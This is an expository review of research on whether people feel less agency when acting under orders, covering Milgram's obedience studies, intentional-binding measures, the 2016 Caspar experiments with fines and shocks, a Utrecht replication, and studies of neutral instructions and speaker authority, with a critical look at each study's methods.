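# Reduced Sense of Agency When Acting Under Orders

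## What the sense of agency is and how it is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. A person who flips a switch and sees the light come on normally has this experience without noticing it. It seems to weaken when people act on someone else's orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) found that people judged the time between a key press and the resulting tone to be longer when an experimenter had told them which key to press than when they chose for themselves. Their brains also responded less to the tone when they were following orders. Many researchers take this to mean that people under orders feel less control over their actions. This interpretation depends on how well time judgements and brain responses to a tone measure that feeling.

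In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited volunteers for what he told them was a study of memory. An experimenter instructed them to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram argued that obedient participants stop seeing themselves as accountable for their actions and come to see themselves as instruments of an authority. He called this the agentic state. "Agentic" here means acting as another person's agent, which is close to the opposite of having a strong sense of agency. In interviews afterwards, a typical answer was "I was just doing what I was told", and Milgram did not think this was merely an excuse.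 But someone who has just hurt a stranger has good reason to say that he did not feel responsible, whether or not it is true, so Caspar and colleagues wanted a measure that did not rely on what people say about themselves.

### Feeling and judgement

The sense of agency is one part of the experience of acting. Wolpe and Rowe (2014), in *Beyond the "urge to move"*, distinguish it from the sense of ownership, the experience of one's limbs as one's own. When an experimenter pushes a participant's finger down onto a key, the finger still feels like hers, but she does not feel that she pressed the key.

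Felt control can also differ from actual control. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes a pantomime task in which volunteers kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When the volunteers heard each movement announced in advance, they reported a high degree of agency over movements they had not made.

Most research on orders presupposes a further distinction, between the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. Synofzik and colleagues define the feeling as registering automatically, and without concepts, whether one is the agent. The judgement is a belief about who initiated the action, which a person forms from the feeling together with context, background knowledge and social norms. Suppose a woman presses a doorbell and every light in the street goes out at that instant. She may briefly feel that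 she caused it, but then judge that she did not, because doorbells do not cause power cuts.

*Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) traces the distinction to a 2008 proposal and adds that the feeling may be conscious even when the person is not reflecting on it. Researchers debate where the feeling comes from. According to one influential account, the comparator model, it arises when the sensory result of a movement matches the result the motor system predicted.

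Orders could in principle affect a person's feeling of agency without affecting their judgment of responsibility, or the reverse. A clerk who stamps a deportation order on instruction may feel entirely in control of the stamp but judge that her superior is responsible. Or she may accept full responsibility even though the act hardly felt like her own. An experiment that measures only the feeling or only the judgment therefore cannot show whether orders changed the other.

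### The rotating clock

The sense of agency is hard to measure by asking people about it, because asking encourages them to reflect. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), working in London, proposed inferring it from people's sense of time. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, they sat nine participants in front of a computer screen showing a clock whose hand went round once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). They took the clock from Benjamin Libet, who had used it in the 1980s to time people's conscious intentions to move.

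In the voluntary condition, participants pressed a key with the right index finger whenever they liked. In the involuntary condition, the experimenters applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement, which made the participant's right hand twitch without any intention to move it. In the sham condition, they delivered the pulse 7 cm further back, where it made a click but caused no movement. Participants then reported where the clock hand had stood at the moment of the press, the twitch or the click.

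In some blocks of trials, the press, twitch, click or tone happened alone, which gave a baseline for how accurately people time a single event. In other blocks, the tone came 250 ms after the press, twitch or click, and participants timed either the tone or the event before it. The shift is the average error in timing an event when it belongs to a pair, minus the average error when it happens alone. The tone seemed to come 15 ms late when it was alone and 31 ms early when it followed a voluntary key press. The shift is therefore −31 − 15 = −46 ms, so the perceived time of the tone moved 46 ms towards the key press. The table gives all the shifts that Haggard and colleagues found; its last column combines the two before it.

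| What came before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Change in the perceived interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Magnetically induced twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Sham pulse (click only) | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

The perceived times of a voluntary act and the tone it caused moved closer together, while those of an involuntary twitch and the same tone moved further apart. The perceived times of the click and the tone changed little. The difference in pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it rests on nine people. Individual judgements also varied widely, with standard deviations between 57 and 89 ms, so the effect shows only in averages over many trials.

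Twelve other participants then timed tones that followed their own key presses by 250, 450 or 650 ms. When the delay stayed constant through a block, they perceived the tone as closer to the press by 97, 35 and 11 ms. When the three delays came in random order, the shift at 250 ms fell to 32 ms, and the tone no longer shifted towards the press at the longer delays. The effect therefore depends heavily on how soon the outcome comes and how predictable it is. Its size also varied between groups, as the same 250 ms delay gave a shift of 46 ms in one group and 97 ms in the other. Comparing orders with free choice therefore requires the same delays in both conditions.

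Haggard and colleagues called the effect intentional binding and suggested that the brain has a specific mechanism for linking intentional actions to their effects. The more neutral name, temporal binding, suits readers who doubt that intention is essential. For instance, *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) explores the possibility that binding reflects a belief that one event caused the other.

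Researchers do not fully understand why voluntary action shortens experienced time. Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, review an experiment by Wenke and Haggard in which people were worse at telling two shocks apart in time after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, but only when the shocks came early in the interval between movement and tone. That would fit an internal clock that slows briefly after a voluntary act and then speeds up to compensate. Moore and Obhi treat this as a first step, since other experiments point to a shift in the perceived time of the events themselves.

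### Estimating the interval

People differ a good deal in how they use the clock, as Wolpe and Rowe point out, and their reports may also be biased. Several researchers have therefore dropped it and asked participants to estimate how many milliseconds passed between the action and the outcome. Caspar and colleagues brought this method, called interval estimation, to the study of orders. Their participants pressed a key and heard a tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms, in random order. Participants knew only that the delay would vary between 0 and 1,000 ms, and they wrote down their estimate after each trial. The experimenters asked them to use the whole range and not to round.

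In an invented example, a tone always comes 500 ms after a key press. A participant estimates the interval at 420 ms when she freely chooses which key to press, and at 480 ms when the experimenter orders her to press one. The interval has therefore shrunk in her experience by 80 ms in the first case and by only 20 ms in the second. Researchers would take the greater shrinkage as stronger binding, and hence as a stronger sense of agency. They would take the 480 ms estimate as a sign that she felt less that she had caused the tone, even though that estimate is more accurate.

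A single estimate of the delay means little by itself, because few people have a firm idea of what 400 ms feels like, and one participant may report 420 ms for a delay that another reports as 300 ms. Researchers therefore compare each participant's estimates between conditions, averaged over dozens of trials. Caspar and colleagues excluded anyone whose estimates did not rise with the real delays, because such a person was probably guessing.

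In a 2008 study that Moore and Obhi describe, people estimated the interval before a tone and, as expected, judged it to be shorter after moving their own hand than after a motor had moved it. The clock method can show whether the perceived time of the action shifted towards the tone or the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the action, but a single interval estimate cannot. The clock method may well also be more reliable, according to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding*, a psychophysiological study. This matters here because much of the evidence about acting under orders consists of interval estimates.

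### Asking people directly

Temporal binding is an implicit measure because participants report a time and need not know that anyone will use it to draw conclusions about their agency. For an explicit measure, researchers ask participants directly. In their second experiment, Caspar and colleagues had participants rate how responsible they had felt in each condition, from 0 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible"). Other researchers ask how much participants felt that their movement had caused the outcome, often on a seven-point scale. These questions differ because a person can be sure that she caused something and still hold whoever gave the order responsible for it.

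Ratings have the weakness already noted in Milgram's interviews, and it can distort them in either direction. After his experiments, Milgram had participants divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that fully obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. This seems to count against the agentic state, but ratings given afterwards cannot settle the question, because participants were looking back at what they had done, when self-blame was likely. Grzyb and Dolinski think that participants may have seen things quite differently while they sat at the shock generator.

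If ratings measure the judgement of agency and binding measures the feeling, the two should sometimes give different results, and they do. Moore and Obhi report a study by Ebert and Wegner in which people pushed or pulled a joystick and saw an object move in the matching or the opposite direction. When the directions matched, people gave shorter interval estimates and claimed more authorship. But the effect on interval estimates was stronger at short delays, while the effect on claimed authorship was relatively strong at long delays.

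Moore and colleagues looked for a sharper split between binding and what people explicitly report. Twenty people pressed a key that produced a tone half the time, at random. After a run of tones, binding grew stronger, as expected if it follows simple associative learning. The same people's stated expectation of another tone tended to drop, much as a gambler expects black after several reds, although the overall trend was not significant. The result is suggestive, but participants were asked whether a tone would come, not who had produced it.

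Implicit and explicit measures of agency hardly correlate across individuals. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, which compared patients with healthy participants, found no significant relation between the strength of binding and questionnaire scores for agency in either group. This result is equally consistent with the view that feeling and judgement of agency are different things and with the view that binding may not measure agency in the first place.

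### The brain's response to the outcome

Electrodes on the scalp provide a measure that doesn't rely on participants' reports. About a tenth of a second after a sound begins, they record a dip in electrical potential called the auditory N1. A deeper dip indicates a stronger brain response to the sound. In the experiments on orders, the sound is the tone that follows the key press, so the N1 measures how strongly the brain processes the outcome of an action. Caspar and colleagues expected a smaller N1 under orders because an earlier study had found larger brain potentials after freely chosen actions than after instructed ones.

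This may seem backwards to readers who know the wider literature. People's brains usually respond less to sounds they produce themselves than to identical sounds from outside, an effect known as sensory attenuation. *Sensory Attenuation of Auditory P2 Responses* cites many studies that found it, most often in the N1. By that standard, a small N1 would point to more agency. Caspar and colleagues found no sign of attenuation in their own data and suggest that their tones came too late for it, since it operates only in a short window after a movement. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a smaller N1 could indicate either more or less agency, depending on the set-up. Attention, age and education can also change the N1's size. It is safest to treat the N1 as a measure of how strongly the brain responds to the tone, and to argue separately for any link with the sense of agency.

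### What "coercion" means in these experiments

Papers in this field regularly call the condition with orders "coercive". The word usually suggests a threat, but there is normally none here. In Caspar and colleagues' experiments, coercion meant that the experimenter stood beside the participant, watched her, and told her on each trial whether to harm the other person. Milgram had also remarked that his experimenter had no power to enforce his commands. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later paper from the same line of research, groups such orders with those that children take from parents and workers from managers.

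*The anti-anxiety drug lorazepam changes implicit behaviors but not explicit evaluations* stresses that people who act under real duress may be victims themselves, under pressure to harm themselves or people they love. By contrast, a coercive order in the laboratory is closer to an instruction from a supervisor who stays in the room.

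## The 2016 experiments: fines and shocks given on command

Some of Milgram's volunteers may have suspected that the shocks they gave were not real. Caspar and colleagues wanted people to do real harm, and to know from experience how it felt to receive it. They tested participants in pairs who took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could make money at the victim's expense. On some trials she chose freely whether to do so, and on others an experimenter told her what to do.

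### The procedure

Sixty female students took part in Experiment 1 at University College London, in pairs who were never friends, relatives or students on the same course. Each pair sat face to face at a table with a keyboard between them, and only the agent could see the screen. In the money version, each participant started with £20, and one of the agent's two keys moved 5p from the victim to the agent. In the shock version, which fewer pairs took part in, that key gave the victim a painful electric shock on the left hand and earned the agent 5p. The other key did no harm and earned nothing.

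A trial under orders had four steps:

1. The experimenter stood next to the agent and told her whether or not to harm the victim.
2. The agent pressed the matching key with her right index finger, at a moment of her own choosing.
3. A tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 ms. It was the same for both keys. If the agent had given a shock, she could see the victim's hand twitch.
4. Both participants wrote down how long they thought the delay had lasted, with a barrier between their answer sheets.

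On free-choice trials, the agent decided whether to do harm, and the experimenters deliberately looked away. In the shock version, they ordered a shock on 30 of the 60 trials in which they gave orders. In the money version, one experimenter ordered the agent to take money 30 times and the other 50 times, to test whether an experimenter who ordered more harm had a different effect.

Two control conditions involved no money or shocks. In the active condition, the agent pressed the space bar whenever she liked and heard a tone. In the passive condition, the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the space bar at an unpredictable moment, and the same tone followed. Each condition had 60 trials, 20 at each delay. Every participant went through all four conditions both as agent and as victim, for 480 trials in all.

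Experiment 2 took place in Brussels with 22 other female students and used only shocks. Participants wore scalp electrodes and waited at least two seconds before each key press to give the recording a quiet baseline. Afterwards they rated how responsible they had felt in each condition. After exclusions, Caspar and colleagues had 39 participants in the money version, 19 in the shock version and 20 in Experiment 2.

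### Longer estimates under orders

When they were free to choose, agents in Experiment 1 took money on an average of 34 of the 60 trials, or gave shocks on 31. Individual agents ranged from never taking money to taking it every time. Among agents who had been victims first, those who had received more shocks went on to give more. Some therefore seem to have retaliated, which suggests that the harm felt real to them.

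In Experiment 1, people estimated the interval at an average of 437 ms under orders and 370 ms under free choice, a difference of 67 ms (p < 0.001). In Experiment 2, the averages were 424.5 and 366 ms, a difference of 58.5 ms (p = 0.001). The real delays averaged 500 ms, so people underestimated them in both conditions, but less under orders. On the usual interpretation, the orders weakened both temporal binding and the sense of agency.

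Participants in the shock version gave longer estimates overall than those in the money version, but orders showed no sign of affecting the two groups differently. When free to choose, participants did not choose harm exactly as often as the experimenters ordered it, so Caspar and colleagues adjusted for the number of harmful trials. This did not change the result in any important way.

Orders lengthened people's estimates about as much when they were told to spare the victim as when they were told to hurt her. The test for a difference gave p = 0.099 in Experiment 1 and p > 0.5 in Experiment 2. The first result is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a modest difference remains possible, but there was no sign of one in Experiment 2. In the money version, people gave somewhat shorter estimates when they took money than when they did not (352 against 375 ms), but there was no evidence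 that this depended on whether they were acting under orders.

An agent whom the experimenter has just told to leave the victim's money alone has no blame to avoid, yet she also judges the interval to be longer. Caspar and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of "distancing" and compare it to the emotional detachment that doctors and soldiers learn. Unless the agent detaches herself from the whole series of trials, this comparison fits poorly with an effect that appears just as readily when nobody suffers. The researchers attribute the effect to the general context of receiving orders, which seems the best reading of the data. If so, the experiments are about taking orders in general at least as much as about taking harmful ones.

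Before the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires on personality and empathy. The more empathetic they were, the more a harmful outcome lengthened their estimates relative to a harmless one, but the effect of orders was only weakly related to empathy or personality. Caspar and colleagues infer that orders affect most people in much the same way. They may be right, but a study of 58 people can easily miss moderate correlations.

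### Brain responses and responsibility ratings

The brain responded less strongly to the tone when the agent was following orders, with the auditory N1 averaging −8.15 microvolts (µV), compared with −10.70 µV under free choice (p = 0.012). Whether a shock accompanied the tone again made no significant difference. Participants later rated their responsibility at 87 out of 100 under free choice and 35 under orders.

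The table compares these results with those of the control conditions. All the figures come from Experiment 2. For interval estimates in the control conditions, the article gives statistical test results but no averages.

| Condition | Interval estimate | Auditory N1 | Responsibility (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice | 366 ms | −10.70 µV | 87 |
| Active (pressing at will, no harm) | No average given; not significantly different from free choice (p > 0.09) | −11.11 µV | 56 |
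| Under orders | 424.5 ms | −8.15 µV | 35 |
| Passive (experimenter moves the finger) | No average given; not significantly different from orders (p > 0.9) | −9.99 µV | 18 |

The N1 figure of −8.15 µV comes from an analysis that needed both harmful and harmless trials from each participant, which seems to have left 17 of the 20. The average across all 20 was −7.93 µV, which Caspar and colleagues used to compare orders with passive movement.

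The conditions rank differently on the three measures. The interval estimates of people who acted under orders did not differ detectably from those of people whose finger the experimenter had pushed down (a passive movement). People acting under orders had a smaller N1 than after a passive movement (p = 0.003), but they felt more responsible (35 versus 18, p = 0.014).

If a small N1 indicated a weak sense of agency, people would have to feel less agency when they press a key on command than when someone else pushes their finger down on it. That is hard to believe, and their own ratings suggest the opposite. The N1 may instead reflect attention, since an agent with an experimenter standing over her and giving instructions has more to think about than the tone. People may have listened less closely in some conditions even though, as Caspar and colleagues point out, the tones were physically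 identical and equally predictable in all of them. The N1 also did not differ clearly between the active and passive conditions (p = 0.086), although the difference in agency between those two is the least in doubt.

A different problem is that the responsibility ratings may partly reflect the moral weight of the outcome. In the active condition, the agent pressed a key whenever she liked and caused a tone. Although she was fully in control of the outcome, the average rating was only 56, well below the 87 for free choice, and individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 40). Participants may have wondered what there was to be responsible for when a key press only produced a beep. Similarly, the legal philosopher Brigaglia (2026) notes in *Obedience and control* that the experiments did not ask people directly about their agency. They asked about responsibility, which is probably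 connected with agency but is not the same thing.

### Does obeying feel passive?

Caspar and colleagues conclude from these results that people who obey orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones. They suggest that orders put the brain into a "passive mode of processing". On this view, "I was only obeying orders" may describe a real difference in experience, although they add that this does not make it a valid legal defence.

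Some of the evidence fits this reading. The average responsibility rating under orders was 17 points above the rating for passive movement and 52 points below the rating for free choice. But the 17-point difference was significant, so the participants evidently did not think that obeying was the same as having their finger moved. The N1 also differed between the two conditions, and was smaller under orders than in passive movement. Only the interval estimates suggest that the two are alike.

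That similarity rests on Caspar and colleagues finding no significant difference between the estimates under orders and those after passive movements (p > 0.6 in Experiment 1 and p > 0.9 in Experiment 2). These high p-values do not show that the two averages are equal, because a study with too few participants to detect a difference can also produce them.

Experiment 2 could have missed a noticeable difference between obeying orders and passive movement on this measure. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the result is compatible with a true difference of around 30 ms in either direction, which is half the size of the effect of orders itself. The calculation assumes that the gap between orders and passive movement varied from person to person about as much as the gap between orders and free choice did.

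To support a claim of equality, researchers can calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. *When the brain says "No!"*, a later brain-imaging study of disobedience, found that neither the content of an order nor the decision to obey it significantly changed people's standardised interval estimates. It also reported Bayes factors below 0.30, which means that the data were more than three times as probable without an effect as with one. The 2016 article reports no Bayes factor comparing orders with passive movement, but other researchers could calculate one from *Data for "Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain"*, the file that Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) released with the article. The file contains each participant's average estimate in the four main conditions but no results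 for individual trials, so it cannot be used to recheck the comparison between harmful and harmless outcomes.

Even firm evidence of equal estimates would be hard to interpret, because the two conditions differ in many ways. Under orders, the agent moved her own finger, chose when to press, earned money on some trials and watched someone lose money or flinch. In the passive condition she did none of this, and she could not tell when the experimenter would push her finger down. Some of these differences might lengthen estimates and others shorten them, so the estimates could be equal by chance. A more informative experiment would vary movement and orders independently. Participants would press the key themselves on some trials and have their finger moved on others, with and without an order in each case, and with the same harm at stake.

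There is also a conceptual objection to calling obedience passive. Brigaglia argues that following an order ordinarily requires voluntary control, because a person has to understand the order and guide her behaviour accordingly. The agents in these experiments had to listen to the instruction, find the right key and press it, but they gave up the decision about whether to do harm. In his view, Caspar and Haggard's research on obedience also implies the stronger claim that a weaker sense of agency makes it harder for people to check an order against their own values and refuse it. This would explain why the findings matter for obedience outside the laboratory. But a judgement about the length of an interval does not measure a person's ability to refuse, and the 2016 experiments did not test it. Caspar and colleagues did ask the Brussels participants how often they would have disobeyed if they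 could have, and this wording suggests that refusal was not a real option.

The 2016 data support the conclusion that people judge the interval to be longer and feel less responsible when they act on orders than when they choose for themselves. It is unknown how closely this resembles the experience of being moved by someone else, so the data don't support the stronger conclusion about passivity.

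### Weaknesses of the design

The comparison between orders and free choice is better supported, since it produced clear differences in both experiments. But the samples were small, especially in the shock version and the EEG experiment, and consisted entirely of female students in their early twenties. Caspar and colleagues tested only women so that gender differences within pairs, or between participants and the female experimenters, could not affect the results. That was sensible, but the experiments leave open whether men or older people would respond the same way.

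In Experiment 1, free choice always came before orders. Caspar and colleagues chose this sequence because agents who had already received orders might have imitated the experimenter's pattern when choosing freely. But anything that changes over a long session, such as fatigue or boredom, could lengthen the later estimates and look like an effect of orders. In Experiment 2 they varied the sequence between participants and found a difference of similar size, which makes this explanation less likely.

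Swapping roles made the harm real and the arrangement fair, but it also meant that half of the agents had just been victims of the person they now faced. Their "free" choices may have been partly revenge, and someone taking revenge might feel an unusually strong sense of agency, which would widen the gap between free choice and orders. In one pair playing for money, relations became so hostile that the experimenter paid both participants the same amount to prevent further trouble.

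The experimenter's behavior also differed between the conditions. She stood beside the agent and watched her while giving orders, but looked away during free choice. Being watched could have made the agent self-conscious or distracted her from the tone. The experimenter also knew which condition was which, and could have influenced the agent without meaning to.

Later studies by members of the same research group make it less likely that the finding was due to chance. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, again found longer interval estimates under orders, this time given by another participant. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, also found an overall effect of orders after standardising each person's estimates to allow for different ways of using the scale. But a replication by other researchers, designed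 to address the specific weaknesses, would be more convincing.

### The Utrecht replication

Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time*, repeated the money version at Utrecht University with three changes. Participants were always agents and a stand-in played the victim, so the participants had nothing to avenge. A random half of the participants began with free choice and the others with orders. The experimenter explained the game in an online meeting and then left. On trials under orders, a recorded male voice told the participant to take the money or not to take it. On free-choice trials, no voice played and the screen showed only the Dutch word for "choose".

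Forty-two people, 27 of them women, provided usable data. They completed 60 trials in each condition, with the same three delays as in London, and estimated the interval on a slider from 0 to 1,000 ms. The average estimate was 370 ms under orders and 348 ms under free choice (p = 0.002). As in 2016, whether they took money did not significantly change the effect. People therefore judge the interval to be longer under orders even without role reversal or an experimenter beside them.

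The effect was much smaller than before, at 21 ms compared with 67 ms in London for money and shocks together. Akyüz and colleagues suggest that testing people at home, where conditions vary, added noise that would lead them to underestimate the effect. But random noise mainly makes an average less precise and does not by itself reduce a difference to a third of its size. Part of the original effect may have come from the experimenter's presence or from having a victim sit across the table. This cannot be determined from the Utrecht study, because its design changed several things at once and only the order of conditions varied between participants.

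Akyüz and colleagues found no sign that the sequence affected the interval estimates and concluded that they could rule out an effect. Their sample was too small to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from their statistical model suggests that the effect of orders could have differed by about 30 ms between the two sequences, more than the whole effect they found. The model also allowed people to differ in their average estimates but not in how strongly orders affected them. Such models tend to overstate certainty, so the p-value of 0.002 probably makes the main result look stronger than it is.

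Starting with orders did affect people's later behaviour and how autonomous they said they felt. People who started with free choice took money on 36% of their free trials, compared with 14% of those trials among people who started with orders. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated their autonomy at an average of 6.0 for free choice and 2.5 for orders. Those who started with orders felt less autonomous even when they were later free to choose (4.9, against 7.0 for those who started with free choice). The sequence had no detectable effect on interval estimates, so this is another case in which implicit and explicit measures gave different results.

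Akyüz and colleagues also did not ask whether participants believed that the other player was real. Eleven of the 42 never took any money, and some may have held back because they suspected that the experimenters were testing their honesty. The study covered only small sums. It had no passive condition or brain recordings, so it provides no evidence on whether obeying feels like being physically moved.

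Binding is also difficult to measure online. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to judge intervals of 200 to 2,600 ms, either by typing an estimate or by pressing a key twice to reproduce the interval. They compared intervals that participants started themselves with intervals that they watched on screen. The two methods gave different and sometimes opposite results, depending on the length of the interval. Where typed estimates differed, people judged the intervals they had started themselves to be longer, which is the reverse of ordinary binding. Silver and colleagues think this reversal may be due to a flaw in their comparison, because an on-screen button press begins abruptly while a real finger movement does not, but the disagreement between the methods remains.

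The Utrecht design avoids that flaw because participants pressed a key themselves in both conditions. A constant lag in someone's keyboard or headphones would also affect both conditions equally and cancel out. It would still be useful to know whether the 21 ms difference appears when people reproduce the interval instead of estimating it.

When the recorded voice gave an order, only the key it named would work, so participants could not disobey. Their longer estimates may therefore reflect the loss of a choice more than submission to another person's authority. Experiments with neutral instructions can test this possibility.

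## Free choice, neutral instruction and command compared

The recorded voice in the Utrecht replication removed one of the participants' two options and told them what to do. It also gave instructions on behalf of the experimenter, who had some authority over them, and sometimes told them to take another person's money. Any of these factors could have lengthened their interval estimates. Because the factors occurred together, comparing free choice with orders shows only their combined effect, regardless of sample size. Separating them requires intermediate conditions, such as a neutral instruction, where participants learn which key to press but nobody exerts authority and no harm is at stake.

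### Fewer options

Orders may weaken binding because they leave only one permitted action. If so, binding should grow with the number of options, because a person with more options decides more of the action herself. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, tested this on 23 students with the rotating clock and a pad of seven buttons. In separate blocks, participants could press one particular button, any of three, or any of seven. They always chose when to press, and every button produced the same tone 200 ms later. Nobody gave orders during the trials, so the one-button blocks amount to a neutral instruction.

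The table shows the shifts in perceived time, which follow from the average timing errors that Barlas and Obhi published.

| Buttons allowed | Shift of the press | Shift of the tone | Total binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 23 ms later | 11 ms later | 12 ms |
| Three | 6 ms later | 24 ms earlier | 30 ms |
| Seven | 47 ms later | 20 ms earlier | 67 ms |

The review *Social Agency as a continuum* describes this as a linear increase in binding, but the statistical tests do not establish one. Total binding differed significantly only between the seven-button and one-button conditions, and Barlas and Obhi used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.06.

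The shifts of the press are also less informative than they look, because the differences in the second column come almost entirely from the blocks without a tone. In those blocks, people placed their press 36, 19 and 58 ms too early. When a tone followed, they placed it 11 to 13 ms too early, however many buttons they had. Barlas and Obhi argue that subtracting the baseline without a tone removes any effect of the extra mental load of choosing, but that works only if the load affects both kinds of block equally. The shifts of the tone are easier to trust because they share a single baseline. People heard the tone over 30 ms earlier when they could choose a button than when they couldn't, and having seven buttons rather than three made no detectable difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that having a choice matters than that more options strengthen binding further.

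In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) used interval estimates, which makes their results easier to compare with the experiments on orders. On each trial, arrowheads on a screen showed the 22 participants which of four keys they could press. An arrowhead and a beep followed the keypress after 100, 300 or 500 ms. Average estimates fell from 432 ms with one permitted key to 419, 413 and 407 ms with two, three and four. The trend was significant (p = 0.003), and fatigue cannot explain it because the conditions came in random order.

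At the 500 ms delay, nearly all of the fall came between one key and two (638 against 599 ms). At 300 ms the fall was spread more evenly, and at 100 ms the number of keys had no detectable effect. In a separate block, participants' ratings of their control rose with the number of keys, from 3.3 to 3.9 on a six-point scale. That block used only the 100 ms delay, so the two measures gave different results at the only delay where both are available.

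*The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that participants in the original 2002 experiment showed strong binding even though they had only one key. Having an action in mind and choosing when to perform it may be enough for binding, and the agents in the 2016 experiments could do both under orders.

### Being told what to do

In *Influencing the Sense of Agency*, a doctoral thesis from Radboud University Nijmegen, Damen (2015) tested the effect of a spoken command when nothing was at stake. Forty-seven American adults took part online. On half of the trials, a recorded voice said "Left" or "Right" before they pressed a key, and on the other half they chose in silence. A tone followed after 500, 900 or 1,300 ms. Participants estimated the interval at 852 ms after a command and 798 ms after a free choice (p = 0.001).

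This difference of 54 ms is close to the 58.5 ms that Caspar and colleagues found in Brussels, where an experimenter gave the orders and the shocks were real. The delays here were longer, however, and the difference was 7% of the free-choice estimate, compared with 16% in Brussels and 6% in the Utrecht replication. It is unclear which comparison is fairer, but in both, the effect of a harmless instruction is within the range found for orders.

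Damen then tested whether the loss of choice explained the reduced sense of agency. Twenty-nine students heard a specific command ("Left" or "Right"), the word "Press", which left the choice open, or nothing. After each tone, they rated on a 100-point scale how strongly they felt that they, not the computer, had produced it. Ratings averaged 60.8 after silence, 57.6 after "Press" and 56.3 after a specific command. Both kinds of command lowered ratings significantly, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Damen concludes that awareness of a command, rather than the loss of options, lowers the sense of agency.

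This may be wrong, because a later experiment in the same thesis suggests that any spoken word has much the same effect. Participants' ratings averaged 72.0 after silence, 66.6 after an instruction and 67.9 after the irrelevant word "Swim". "Swim" therefore lowered ratings about three quarters as much as the instruction did, which looks more like distraction than obedience. In the Utrecht replication, a voice played only on trials under orders, so distraction may account for some of the 21 ms difference. *Only giving orders?* gives evidence that the added instruction alone cannot explain the effect of orders in the shock experiments.

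Distraction cannot easily explain another of Damen's results. Twenty students saw the word "left" or "right" for a fifth of a second and then pressed whichever key they liked. They rated their agency at 63.9 on average when they pressed the key the word named and 70.1 when they pressed the other one, although the word was equally distracting in both cases. When the word appeared too briefly to notice, the pattern reversed, with averages of 69.8 for the named key and 65.1 for the other. People seem to feel less agency when they know they may have followed a prompt. But the students chose when to follow the word, and they may have done so on trials when they were already paying less attention.

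Most of this evidence consists of ratings, and the findings may not apply to binding. One further experiment used time estimates. In it, 31 students held down a mouse button to inflate a balloon on the screen while a voice they were supposed to ignore spoke. They judged the inflation to last 4.11 seconds when the voice said "Press" and 3.93 seconds when it said "Stop" (p = 0.016). That fits Damen's view, but the students were timing their own continuing action and overestimated it by about a second, so the task differs greatly from ordinary binding tasks.

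### The speaker's authority

According to Milgram's theory of the agentic state, people should feel less agency when the person instructing them has more authority. Damen expected this too, but found the opposite in three experiments. Participants in each experiment pressed keys on instruction and rated how much they, rather than the computer, had produced a tone.

Twenty-six students rated their agency at 74.2 on average when a deep, confident voice instructed them and 71.0 when a high, hesitant one did (p = 0.01). Another 23 rated it at 70.2 after loud instructions and 67.6 after instructions of normal volume. In the third experiment, the experimenter sat in the room for half of the trials and spoke through a loudspeaker for the rest. Participants felt more subject to his instructions when he was in the room (5.2 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale), yet their agency ratings were higher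 (71.1 against 66.6). His presence raised the ratings even on trials where he gave no instruction and they chose freely.

That last result suggests that being watched made people concentrate harder, which is one of Damen's explanations. A loud voice could have done the same without conveying authority. No condition had a person without authority in the room, so the effect may come from having anyone present. A participant can also be quite sure that she produced a tone while feeling that she did it for somebody else.

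The finding is still relevant to the 2016 experiments, where the experimenter watched the agent only while giving orders. If an experimenter's presence strengthens the sense of agency, this arrangement would have made the effect of orders look smaller than it was. But Damen did not measure interval estimates in the experiments behind this finding, and their only outcomes were harmless tones. He suggests that authority might have the reverse effect when the outcome is a shock to another person, because people would rather not feel that they caused it.

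### A person, a robot or a chatbot

*Social influences on the sense of agency* (Edwards, 2025), a master's thesis from McMaster University, describes two experiments that Barlas published in 2019. Participants took instructions from a person or from a robot, which was presented as either autonomous or not autonomous. Instructions weakened binding and lowered control ratings compared with free choice, but their source made no significant difference.

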